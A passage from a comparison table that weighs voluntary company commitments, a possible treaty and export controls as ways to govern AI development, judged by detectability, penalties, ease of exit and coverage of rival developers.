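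| Can others detect a breach? | Only with the access that companies allow | Yes for large declared sites, if inspectors can enter; small secret projects are hard to find | Often for shipments, though smuggling continues; harder for copied weights and rented chips |
| Does a breach cost more than it gains? | Rarely, unless a law or contract adds a penalty | Possibly, if governments punish their own companies and one another | Often, because penalties include large fines, prison and a ban on exporting |
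| Is it hard to rewrite or leave? | No; a company can do either | Harder, though a state can usually withdraw after giving notice | Companies can't leave, but the government can change the rules overnight |
| Does it cover the rivals that matter? | Only those that sign; no Chinese developer signed either joint text of 2026 | It could cover both American and Chinese developers, but no such treaty exists | It limits foreign developers' supplies and American developers' transfers, but not research at home |
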